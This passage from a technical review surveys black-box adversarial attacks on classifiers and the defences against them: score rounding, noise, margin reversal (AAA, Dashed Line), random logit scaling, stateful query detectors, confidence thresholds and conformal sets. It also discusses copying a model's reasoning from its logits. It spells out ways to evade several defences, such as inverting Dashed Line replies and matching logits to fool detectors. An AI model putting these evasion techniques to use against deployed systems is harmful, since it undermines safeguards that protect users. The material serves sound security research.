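The students in the first two rows were trained on the teacher's predictions on the problems but not on its worked answers, so the comparison doesn't show that text contains more information than logits. An attacker who collects the logits for each token as the teacher writes an answer gets the reasoning as well. The gap between top 20 and full logits depended on the task. On programming problems, the top 20 logits recovered 46.3% of the gain and full logits recovered 44.4%, while generated solutions recovered all of it.

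The student and teacher had the same design and size, which probably made copying easier. But DeepSeek's developers had already shown with R1 that a model can learn to reason from another model's written reasoning, without access to its logits. Hiding log-probabilities is therefore little protection if a service displays the full reasoning. Nie and colleagues did not train a student on final answers alone, so their results don't show how much protection hiding the reasoning would add.

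### The case for keeping log-probabilities

Users need a model's output probabilities to check its calibration, meaning whether answers with a stated probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time. Outside researchers need them to study commercial models the way Fedzechkina and colleagues studied public ones.

Auditors can use output probabilities to detect unannounced changes to a model. The space that a model's logits occupy depends on its output matrix W, so it acts as a signature. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but stay in the same space, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the provider has changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the space itself changes, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it.

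Log-probabilities can also show whether one company has built its product on another's model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that language models memorise text from late in their training better than text from early on. The original developer measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each training example and checks whether later examples score higher. If the developer shuffled the examples before training, an unrelated model should show no such pattern. In tests on more than 40 models derived from public ones, the chance of a pattern at least as strong arising by accident was at most about 1 in 100 million for all but six models.

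This check is harder without log-probabilities. One version uses only the suspect's text but needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer has to repeat part of the original training. In *Echoes within the Reasoning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) hide an ownership mark in a model's reasoning. Reading the mark requires the top K log-probabilities, so a company that has stolen the model can defeat the check by returning only text.

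In 2024 Finlayson and two colleagues argued that these benefits outweigh the harms. They said that a competitor cannot rebuild a model from its width alone, and that prompt recovery was already a known threat. In 2025 the three of them and Nazir showed that the same structure could more than double the rate of exact prompt recovery, which weakens their second point. Returning a few log-probabilities without logit bias would block the known ways of collecting full outputs and still let users check calibration. But it would also stop auditors from using the signature test, which needs full outputs.

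## Hiding, rounding and distorting the scores

A service can make score-based attacks harder by changing what it returns. The most drastic option is to return only labels, which hides the margin but also withholds the confidence values that honest users want. Returning a short list of scores protects less, because an untargeted attacker needs only the top two. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) remark in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that a defender can easily stop score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise to them. They don't test either method, and the experiments with noise below suggest that stopping these attacks is not so easy.

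### Rounding

Suppose a service rounds every probability to two decimal places. The two-input logistic model from earlier gives a score of 0.6900 at (0.5, 0.2). If the attacker lowers x₁ by 0.01, the score falls to 0.6857, but both replies are 0.69 and the attacker learns nothing. If they lower x₁ by 0.05, the score falls to 0.6682, the reply is 0.67, and the attacker learns that lowering x₁ lowers the score. Rounding hides the effect of small steps but not large ones, and Square Attack takes large steps, since it moves whole blocks of pixels to the edge of the budget.

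An attacker can also use each rounding threshold like a decision boundary. At a point where the rounded score switches between 0.69 and 0.68, the attacker can test random directions the way HopSkipJump does, without first reaching the real boundary.

Rounding hinders an attacker most when the model is very confident. Scores of 0.996 and 0.9999 both become 1.00, so the attack starts without any signal, and honest users can't tell the two scores apart either.

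### Adding noise to the input

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, point out that query attacks assume the reply corresponds exactly to the input the attacker sent. A defender can break this assumption by adding a little noise to each input before classifying it. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) gives the rule as

reply = M(x + νv)

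where M is the model, v is fresh random noise from a normal distribution, and ν sets its size.

In the logistic model, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.02. When ν is 0.02, the noise in the difference between two replies has a standard deviation of about 0.063, about three times the change the attacker is trying to measure. The attacker would get the direction wrong about 38% of the time.

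More noise confuses the attacker more but also causes more wrong answers. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) measured both effects on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the classifier RegNet-Y had labelled correctly. Noise with ν = 0.01 left 97.7% of the labels correct, and ν = 0.02 left 95.7%. A Square Attack of up to 2,500 queries reduced accuracy to 3.1% without a defence, 49.8% with ν = 0.01 and 53.8% with ν = 0.02.

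### Reversing the slope of the margin

A defender can avoid these extra mistakes by letting the model classify the original input and changing only the scores. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a defence of this kind, called AAA. AAA makes the margin appear to rise when it is really falling, so an attacker who keeps only the changes that appear to lower the margin moves away from the decision boundary.

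AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and calculates the middle of the interval that contains the true margin l:

c = (⌊l/τ⌋ + ½) · τ

The linear version then reports 2c − l, which reflects the margin about that midpoint. The sine version reports

l − ατ · sin(π(1 − 2(l − c)/τ))

which replaces the sudden jumps between intervals with a smooth wave. The usual settings are τ = 6 and, for the sine version, α = 0.7. For true margins between 0 and 6, the midpoint is 3.

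| True margin (logits) | Linear version reports | Sine version reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.6 |

Suppose an attacker has a picture with a true margin of 5 and finds a change that lowers it to 4. Under the linear version, the reported margin rises from 1 to 2, so the attacker rejects the change. They accept changes that raise the true margin towards 6, because these lower the reported margin towards zero. The attack seems close to success, but the picture is stuck as far from the boundary as this interval allows.

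AAA adjusts the logits over 100 small optimisation steps to bring the margin near its target while keeping the top probability near a calibrated value. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 2,500 queries, Square Attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.09%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 80.59% with the linear version of AAA and 67.44% with adversarial training. QueryNet, an attack that trains substitute models on the attacked model's outputs, reduced accuracy with AAA further, to 49.63%.

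### How an attacker escapes by turning round

An attacker who knows about the linear version can accept changes that raise the reported margin. In the example, this lowers the true margin from 5 towards zero, where the label flips. If the true margin starts above 6, the attacker has to get past the jump at 6, where the reported margin drops from almost 12 to almost 0. Only a search for lower values would accept that drop, so the attacker has to switch to one at that point.

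The sine version was meant to stop both kinds of search. As the true margin falls from 6, the reported margin falls until the true value is about 4.3, rises until it is about 1.7, and then falls again. An attacker who always looks for lower reported margins gets stuck at 4.3. One who switches direction after getting stuck can follow the rising reported margin to 1.7, switch again and reach zero. This may not work, because the reported margin also rises from 4.3 back towards 6, and the attacker may drift that way instead.

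Chen and colleagues had tested searches in the opposite direction and in both directions, and the sine version kept accuracy above 76%. But they allowed only 100 queries, which gave the attacker little time to get stuck and reverse direction. Two groups later tested attacks that switch direction repeatedly. Fu and colleagues modified Square Attack to reverse after 23 steps without progress, which cut RegNet-Y's accuracy under the sine version from 61.7% to 41.5%. The Pendulum attack, by Dashtbani and colleagues, switches after ten failed steps. This raised the success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 45.8% to 81.4%, though successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115.

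### Breaking the margin into dashes

Reversal works because AAA's reported margin keeps rising or falling over long stretches, so the attacker can find out which direction helps and follow it. Dashed Line Defense, which Fu and colleagues published in February 2026, makes these stretches very short. Let b be the start of the interval that contains the true margin, and r the distance from b to the margin. The defence reports one of two values:

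high = b + hτ + (1 − h)r
low = b + hτ − hr

Narrow stripes within each interval determine which of the two lines gives the reply. The experiments used τ = 6, h = 0.3 and stripes 0.12 wide, so a small change in the true margin could move the reply from one line to the other. For example, true margins of 5.00, 4.90, 4.75 and 4.65 give replies of 0.30, 5.23, 0.38 and 5.06.

As the attacker gets closer to the boundary, the reported margin falls on the high line and rises on the low line. An attacker who looks for lower values will eventually accept a picture on the low line, and every better picture in the same interval then has a higher reported margin. An attacker who looks for higher values gets stuck on the high line in the same way.

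Fu and colleagues prove a limit on attack success for a version that picks the line at random. If the true margin starts at τ or more and changes by less than s at each step, an ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋, even with unlimited queries, where p is the probability of picking the high line. With p at 0.5, this limit is about 0.05% if s is 0.5 but 25% if s is 2, so the guarantee is much weaker against attacks that take large steps.

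The experiments compared four rules for deciding which changes Square Attack keeps. The ordinary rule accepts a change only if it lowers the reported margin. Random acceptance also keeps half of the worse pictures. Simulated annealing accepts a worse picture with probability exp(−increase/temperature), with the temperature starting at 25 and falling by 0.3% per step. The fourth rule is reversal. The table shows the accuracy of RegNet-Y under each rule.

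| Attack tactic | No defence | Input noise, ν = 0.02 | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Random acceptance | 32.4% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 58.4% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |
| Reversal | 6.9% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |

The linear version of AAA does slightly better than Dashed Line under simulated annealing but much worse under reversal. Dashed Line's worst result is 66.3%, while an attacker who picks the right tactic can reduce linear AAA to 17.5%.

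Simulated annealing is a weak attack on an undefended model, leaving 61.5% accuracy, because it accepts so many bad changes. It is almost as effective against Dashed Line, probably because it relies little on the scores. Distorting the scores cannot prevent the successes that an attack gets from trying many large changes.

The four tactics also leave out a simpler attack. A reply is on the high line if it is above b + hτ and on the low line otherwise, so anyone who knows τ and h can work out the true margin from one reply. A reply of 5.23 is above 1.8, so it is on the high line and the true margin is (5.23 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9. A reply of 0.30 is on the low line, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5.0. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can get the reported margin by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the top two. The defence therefore depends on keeping τ and h secret,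 and an attacker might estimate them by sending a series of gradually changing pictures and plotting the replies.

Fu and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows the defence, but only for the random version. That attacker can send the same picture until two different replies come back and then use the higher one. They say this takes five queries on average when both lines are equally likely, but it actually takes three. They recommend the fixed stripes partly because the same picture always gets the same reply.

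### Random scaling and the averaging attack

Random Logit Scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues published in July 2026, multiplies all the logits by one random number:

z′ = m · z, with m drawn evenly from a range such as 0.5 to 10

Because m is positive, the classes stay in the same order. In the earlier example with logits of 2.0 for "car", 1.0 for "truck" and 0.1 for "cow", the probability of "car" is 50% when m is 0.5 and 99% when m is 5. If an attacker lowers the true margin from 1.0 to 0.8 but m changes from 0.5 to 5 between queries, the reported margin rises from 0.5 to 4.0.

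The defence draws a new m for every query, so the attacker can send each picture k times and average the replies, which shrinks the random error as 1/√k. With m between 0.5 and 10, a single reported margin typically varies by about 52% of its average. Averaging 100 replies reduces this to about 5%, which is accurate enough for the attacker to see which larger changes help. The average is too high because m averages 5.25, but this doesn't matter when the attacker only compares pictures.

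Averaging worked in tests on CIFAR-10, but it required more queries per step. Square Attack succeeded on about 40% of pictures with one reply per step, 55% with ten and 74% with 100. Input noise was a weaker defence. With ν at 0.01, the success rate rose from 57% with one reply to 83% with ten and 97% with 25.

The attacker may not need to average at all. Every logit has the same multiplier, so it cancels out of a ratio such as

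(z_car − z_truck) / (z_car − z_cow)

This ratio is 1.0/1.9, or about 0.53, for every value of m, and it reaches zero exactly when the score for "truck" equals the score for "car". An attacker who receives logits or log-probabilities for three classes could try to lower the ratio with one query per picture. Dashtbani and colleagues did not test such an attack, although their set-up returns the scaled logits.

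### Choosing scores that imply the wrong gradient

Averaging cannot remove an error that is the same every time. The Gradient Confusion Defense, which Javeri and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore uses no randomness. The defender has the model's parameters and can calculate the true gradient of the margin, f. The defence then looks for false probabilities ỹ whose margin, f̃, has a very different gradient:

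minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ such that ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

Here ŷ is the true list of probabilities and ξ limits the total change to it. The inner product ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The problem is hard to solve exactly because the false gradient depends on the probabilities that the defence is still choosing. Javeri and colleagues approximate the solution by assuming that the false logits change with the input in the same way as the real ones. If the result has a different top class, the defence restores the original one. On ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time.

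The false gradient only partly misleads the attacker. On ten ImageNet pictures, it was about 25 to 84 degrees away from the true one, and often near 50. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the average was 25 to 28 degrees. At any angle below 90 degrees, a small enough step against the false gradient still lowers the true margin. At 50 degrees, each step makes about 64% of the progress it would make in the right direction. For a random search with very small steps, Javeri and colleagues' theory implies that an error of 50 degrees makes the attacker's decisions wrong about 28% of the time. The defence should therefore slow an attack down more than block it, so the limit of 1,000 queries in their experiments is important.

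Within that limit, Gradient Confusion cut Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 43.4% for the sine version of AAA and 47.3% for Random Logit Scaling. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, AAA did better, with a success rate of 26.7% for the attack compared with 33.8% under Gradient Confusion.

Javeri and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks, meaning attacks redesigned to beat a defence, on ViT-B/16. The table gives their success rates.

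| Defence | Averaging ten replies | Switching direction (Pendulum) |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

The comparison uses the higher figure in each row, which puts Gradient Confusion ahead with 30.1%. But the ordinary Square Attack reached 33.8% against it on the same model, so neither adaptive attack was the strongest available. Averaging is also a weak test of a defence that always gives the same reply to a repeated query, because nine of every ten queries are wasted. When the Square Attack is included, Gradient Confusion still has the lowest worst-case figure of the three, but its lead over Random Logit Scaling shrinks from about six percentage points to at most two and a half.

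### What remains when the label is correct

AAA, Dashed Line, Random Logit Scaling and Gradient Confusion are all designed to keep the model's label, so they reduce accuracy little or not at all, but they also do nothing against decision-based attacks. Input noise is a partial exception because it can change labels near the decision boundary, where these attacks make their measurements.

These defences also do little to stop transfer attacks. The tests of the five defences use norm-bounded pixel changes. False scores would offer little protection in a small semantic space, such as hue shifts or rotations, where an attacker can often succeed with labels alone.

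### What false scores cost honest users

Honest users receive the same false scores as attackers. One common measure of the harm is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across predictions grouped by their stated confidence. Dashtbani and colleagues measured it for several defences on a CIFAR-10 network.

| Defence | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
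| AAA, sine | 2.2% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 3.0% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 4.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 4.0% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 4.5% |

Even a small increase in calibration error, from 2.7% to 4.5%, can mean that the confidence scores no longer carry any information. The network was 95.5% accurate, so a service that reported 100% confidence in every answer would also have a calibration error of 4.5%. Random Logit Scaling with the wider range comes very close to this. It multiplies the logits by several hundred, which pushes nearly every top probability to 1, so users could no longer tell a doubtful answer from a safe one.

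AAA reduces the calibration error, but at least part of the improvement may come from its use of temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one fixed number. A developer could apply the same correction to an undefended model. A good average can also hide errors on individual pictures, and AAA's reflection of margins makes it harder to rank the pictures correctly.

Fu and colleagues report no calibration results for Dashed Line, but its formula can reverse which of two predictions appears more confident. Suppose two pictures each have only two plausible classes. One has a true margin of 5, or 99% confidence, and the other has a true margin of 1, or 73%. With the settings from the experiments, the defence reports margins of 0.30 and 2.50, or 57% and 92%. If these were medical scans and a hospital sent the less certain one to a specialist, it would send the wrong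 one.

Gradient Confusion changes the scores most. In Javeri and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, it moved an average of 29 percentage points of probability between classes, compared with about 17 for Random Logit Scaling, 14 for AAA and 6 for input noise. It also makes each prediction take about 15% longer.

These drawbacks are easiest to accept where users need only the label, but such a service could withhold the scores altogether. False scores make more sense where users need a rough idea of confidence. In that case the defender has to show that the scores are still informative, and calibration error alone is not enough to show this.

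### Detecting an attack from its queries

A defender can also leave the replies unchanged and look for signs of an attack in the queries. Most query attacks send many slightly different versions of one picture, while ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and checking whether each new one is unusually close to earlier ones. The paper also introduced query blinding, a class of attacks designed to evade such detectors.

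Their detector also clears its history after each detection. According to *Blacklight* (2020), it therefore catches only a small share of an attack's queries, and an attacker with several accounts can continue. Blacklight instead compares queries across all accounts. It cuts each picture into short runs of pixel values, converts them into compact codes called hashes, and looks for past queries that share many of these hashes. *AdvQDet* (2024) also looks for the most similar past query.

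All these detectors need a threshold for how similar queries must be to count as suspicious. A high threshold misses attacks whose queries vary more, and a low one flags honest users who send similar pictures. Security cameras are a difficult case because consecutive frames are often almost identical. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these systems.

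In June 2026 Lee and colleagues proposed using the model's scores to tell the two apart. Their method has two phases:

1. **Find similar queries.** The detector rounds pixel values coarsely, using a secret random offset, and compares random sections of each picture with sections of earlier ones. It groups similar queries into sequences.
2. **Look for a pattern over time.** Once a sequence has at least 15 queries, the detector takes the label of the first picture and lists its score for every picture in order. It then tests whether nearby scores in the list are related.

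An attack builds each query on the results of earlier ones, so the score for the original label tends to drift. In frames from a fixed camera, Lee and colleagues expect the score to vary without a trend. The Ljung–Box test measures the difference with

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ_k r_k² / (n − k)

where n is the number of queries and r_k is the correlation between scores that are k queries apart. A large Q is unlikely if the scores are unrelated, and the detector flags the sequence if the probability of such a large value is below 2.5%.

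They hid the first 50 queries of several attacks among ordinary ImageNet pictures and camera frames. The new method caught almost all the attack queries and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. Blacklight caught 91% but wrongly flagged 42%, and adjusting it to avoid false alarms reduced its detection rate to 54%. In a separate test with 100 sequences of successive camera frames, Blacklight flagged 96 and the new method flagged none. A moving camera could be harder to handle because the score for "stop sign" should rise steadily as a car approaches one, and the new method might wrongly flag this as an attack.

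The detector uses the true scores even if the service returns only labels, so it can catch the decision-based attacks that score distortion cannot stop. Lee and colleagues tested it against Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump as well as score-based attacks. They also tried OARS, which probes a detector to find how much random noise makes queries look unrelated. Against Blacklight, HopSkipJump with OARS succeeded on 35% of 20 ImageNet pictures, and Boundary Attack with OARS succeeded on 55%. Neither succeeded against the new method's first phase within 50,000 queries.

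Attacks that need few queries are harder to catch. The new method took up to about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Many of the Square Attack runs and semantic searches described earlier would finish before the detector had received the 15 queries it needs. Large changes in colour or angle also alter most of the pixel values that the first phase compares, so it might not match versions of the same picture.

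## How the surrounding system can use confidence

A car's controller can use its classifier's confidence scores to adjust how cautiously the car drives. Seshia and colleagues made this one of their four proposals in 2018. They also suggested that confidence could help testers prioritise the most serious failures. A company can do both even if it hides the scores from outsiders or shows them distorted ones. But the scores help only if confidence tends to be low when the label is wrong, including when an attacker has caused the mistake.

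### A loss that ignores hesitant mistakes

Seshia and colleagues tried to discourage confident mistakes by training their cow detector with a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, k + max over i ≠ l of ŷᵢ − ŷ_l)

Here ŷ_l is the score of the correct class l, and the rest of the formula measures how far the highest-scoring wrong class leads it. When k is 0, the penalty for every mistake equals that lead. When k is −0.1, a wrong answer that leads the correct class by 55% to 45% gets no penalty, while one that leads by 90% to 10% gets a penalty of 0.7.

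They tested the trained networks on ordinary pictures and on counterexamples, which were pictures that the original network, trained with cross-entropy, had got wrong.

| k | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, counterexamples | Log-loss, ordinary | Log-loss, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 11% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| −0.01 | 77% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| −0.05 | 52% | 67% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 89% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
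| −0.25 | 51% | 77% | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Seshia and colleagues conclude that penalising confident mistakes improves accuracy on counterexamples and lowers it on ordinary pictures. They call the result preliminary, and it may have a less encouraging explanation. Every log-loss in the table (the average cross-entropy, or −log p for the correct class) is between 0.68 and 0.70, and a two-class network that always answers fifty-fifty has a log-loss of ln 2, or 0.693.

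An average loss near 0.69 could also come from a mix of confident right and confident wrong answers. The second row rules this out for the counterexamples, because that network got all of them wrong. Each correct label therefore had a probability of at most 0.5, which gives a loss of at least 0.693. The average can be as low as 0.70 only if nearly all the probabilities were just under 0.5.

The loss encourages fifty-fifty answers. Neither class leads in such an answer, so the loss is already at its minimum of zero for any k of zero or less. Even with k at 0, accuracy on ordinary pictures was 69%, compared with 95% for the original network.

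When all the scores are so close to 0.5, tiny differences decide the labels. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50% if half the pictures show cows. The network with k at −0.1 may have given nearly every picture the same label, which would also produce 89% on the counterexamples if 89% of them had that label. There may also have been very few counterexamples. If the test set was the 200 pictures held out from training, an accuracy of 95% leaves about ten errors, and all five accuracies on the counterexamples are close to multiples of one ninth. The rise from 11% to 89% could be a change from one correct label out of nine to eight.

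The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea, but doesn't refute it. A better test would count confident mistakes and check that the network stays confident when it is right.

### Acting only above a threshold

A controller can require the confidence to reach a threshold before it acts on a label, and otherwise brake, slow down or ask a person. Researchers call not using the label "abstention" or "rejection", and they call the share of inputs on which the system acts on the label its "coverage".

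Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures. It gets 8 wrong out of the 800 it labels with a confidence of at least 0.9, 32 out of the 150 between 0.6 and 0.9, and 20 out of the 50 below 0.6.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong labels acted on | Error rate when acting | Pictures referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60 | 6.0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 40 | 4.2% | 50 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 8 | 1.0% | 200 |

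The threshold of 0.9 prevents 52 errors but also refers 148 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. If a wrong label does as much harm as 20 referrals, the total harm, measured in referrals, is 1,200 when the system always acts, 850 at the intermediate threshold and 360 at 0.9, so 0.9 is best. If a wrong label does only as much harm as two referrals, the totals are 120, 130 and 216, and the system should always act. If the scores are well calibrated and an error does c times as much harm as a referral, the best threshold is 1 − 1/c, which is 0.95 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

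Referrals can cause serious problems in a moving car. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that rejects an altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may be unable to determine how fast to drive, and a person may have to step in.

### Attacks that aim for high confidence

A threshold stops an attack that only just changes the label. If the attack ends with "truck" at 0.45 and "car" at 0.44, a controller with a threshold of 0.9 rejects the picture. But the attacker can keep going and maximise the confidence of the wrong label:

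max over δ of max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ)

where f_k is the probability of class k. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, ran attacks of this kind on networks whose thresholds rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean pictures. With an L-infinity budget of 0.03, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 100% despite its threshold. The rate counts only pictures of which some version within the budget passes the threshold.

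Their own method, CCAT, trains a network to lose confidence as a picture moves away from the original. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give the correct label throughout the norm ball, and says nothing about what to do outside it. CCAT instead sets this target for an attacked picture:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for all K classes)
λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

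Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 100% on the original picture, about 41% at a tenth of the budget and almost exactly 10% at half the budget. They expected confidence to stay low beyond the budget, so that a threshold would also catch attacks the network had not seen in training.

The table gives error rates at the 1% threshold, using the worst result from several attacks on each picture. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

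| Attack budget | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L-infinity 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2 of 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1 of 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |

CCAT helped most against L2 and L1 attacks, which neither network had trained on. However, the 39.1% combines seven attacks with 84 restarts, and the best single run reached only 23.6%. Because the separate runs succeeded on such different pictures, a better attack may well succeed on more of them.

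Chen and colleagues later built stronger attacks, and CCAT lost its advantage. On SVHN, CCAT failed on 54.7% of pictures, compared with 53.9% for adversarial training with a confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 72.3% for CCAT and 50.0% for adversarial training. These rates also count mistakes and rejections on clean pictures, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

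An attacker may also want the system to abstain, for example to make a car brake for no reason. Chen and colleagues found that for 99.3% of MNIST test images, some change of 0.02 or less made CCAT reject the input. This is partly because, with a training budget of 0.3, a change of 0.02 lowers the training target for the correct digit to about 55%.

Chen and colleagues count the rejection of a slightly altered picture as a failure. Their defence runs a short PGD attack on every incoming picture and rejects the picture if a very small change alters its label. Suppose every clean picture is at least 6/255 from the decision boundary, and the system rejects anything within 2/255 of it. A picture changed by up to 4/255 then keeps its correct label and stays outside the rejection zone. A change of 8/255 may push a picture across the boundary, but by at most 2/255, so the system rejects any picture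 that crosses.

Real networks have smaller margins on many pictures. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Chen and colleagues counted it as a failure if a model rejected a picture changed by up to a tenth of that budget. CCAT failed on every picture, adversarial training with a confidence threshold failed on 50.1%, and the same training with the new check failed on 43.3%. The check also adds ten PGD steps to each prediction.

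### Detectors that read the logits

Some detectors look for signs of an attack in the full set of logits, not just the top score. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) observed in *The Odds are Odd* that pictures produced by common attacks are fragile, and that random noise tends to push their logits back towards the true class. Their detector adds noise to a picture many times and measures how much every other class gains on the predicted one.

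For example, an attacked picture of a car might have logits of 6 for "truck" and 5 for "car", which become 4 and 6 when averaged over added noise. "Car" goes from 1 behind "truck" to 2 ahead, a gain of 3. On a clean picture of a truck, "car" might gain only 0.3. The detector flags a picture if any class gains on the predicted class by more than a threshold chosen for that pair. Roth and colleagues reported that the detector caught 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with under 1% false alarms, and that even an attacker who knew about it could not evade it.

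Two groups soon evaded this detector by copying the logits of ordinary pictures. In *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019), the attacker averages the logits of ordinary pictures in the target class, once with noise and once without, then adjusts the attacked picture until its logits match both averages. The detector caught at most 2.2% of these attacked pictures, even when set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean ones.

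Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on these attacks. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attacker targeted it directly. Repeating the cycle of attack and retraining produced a detector that caught 2.9%, fewer than flagging 5% of pictures at random would have caught. They concluded that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, although they tested only one network on one dataset.

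*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains why the detector did so well in its original tests. PGD produces unusually confident mistakes, and Carlini and Wagner's attack stops unusually close to the decision boundary, so both are easy to detect. An attack that matched the logits of a single ordinary image from another class cut the detection rate to 17%, and making the match hold under noise cut it to zero. Logit matching is harder against adversarially trained networks, so the detector might work better with them.

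Strong claims about detectors are also doubtful for a theoretical reason. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector that works up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. When the detector rejects a picture, the new classifier searches within ε/2 for a picture that the detector accepts and returns that picture's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within ε/2. Any picture it finds is within ε of the original, where the detector accepts only correctly labelled pictures, so the returned label is correct.

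The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof can be used to check published results. One detector's reported 75% accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9 implied that a classifier could reach 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr found that the results reported for 12 of 14 detectors, most of which had not been tested against adaptive attacks, implied classifiers better than the state of the art. The proof works for any true distance measure, which could include distances between scene descriptions. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of their size is not a true distance.

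Newer detectors often use a network's internal activity as well as its outputs. *GraphRectify* (2026), for instance, ends its evaluation with attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time.

### Returning a set of labels

A classifier can also return every label that remains plausible. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The common "split" version works as follows:

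1. **Score.** The developer sets aside n labelled pictures after training and gives each a nonconformity score, such as 1 minus the probability of its correct label.
2. **Set the threshold.** The developer chooses an acceptable miss rate α and sorts the scores. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 pictures and an α of 0.1, it is the 90th smallest.
3. **Predict.** For a new picture, the set contains every label whose score is at most q.

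If q is 0.80, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.20. For the picture with probabilities of 0.66 for "car", 0.24 for "truck" and 0.10 for "cow", the set contains "car" and "truck". A controller could brake whenever the set contains an obstacle.

*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) states the guarantee as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where C(X) is the set for a new picture X and Y is its true label. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it is an average. Coverage could be 95% by day and 70% at night, and still be 90% overall if a fifth of the pictures come from the night.

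The guarantee also requires the new picture and the calibration pictures to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that an attacked picture is not exchangeable with clean ones, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites evidence that standard attacks such as PGD can defeat conformal prediction.

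### Conformal sets that hold under attack

The basic repair is to raise the threshold from q to q + M, where M is an upper limit on how much an attack can raise a score. If the true label's score was at most q before the attack, it is at most q + M afterwards, so the label stays in the set. In the example, an M of 0.15 raises the threshold to 0.95. The set then contains every label with a probability of at least 5%. All three labels meet that condition, so the set gives the controller no information.

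Much of the research therefore tries to find tighter limits or ways to calculate them with less computation. A 2021 method derived its limit from randomised smoothing, which needs many noisy copies of each input. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy, but its guarantee is weaker. Earlier methods ensure that any label covered before the attack stays covered, while this one ensures coverage only on average over the random noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break the guarantee.

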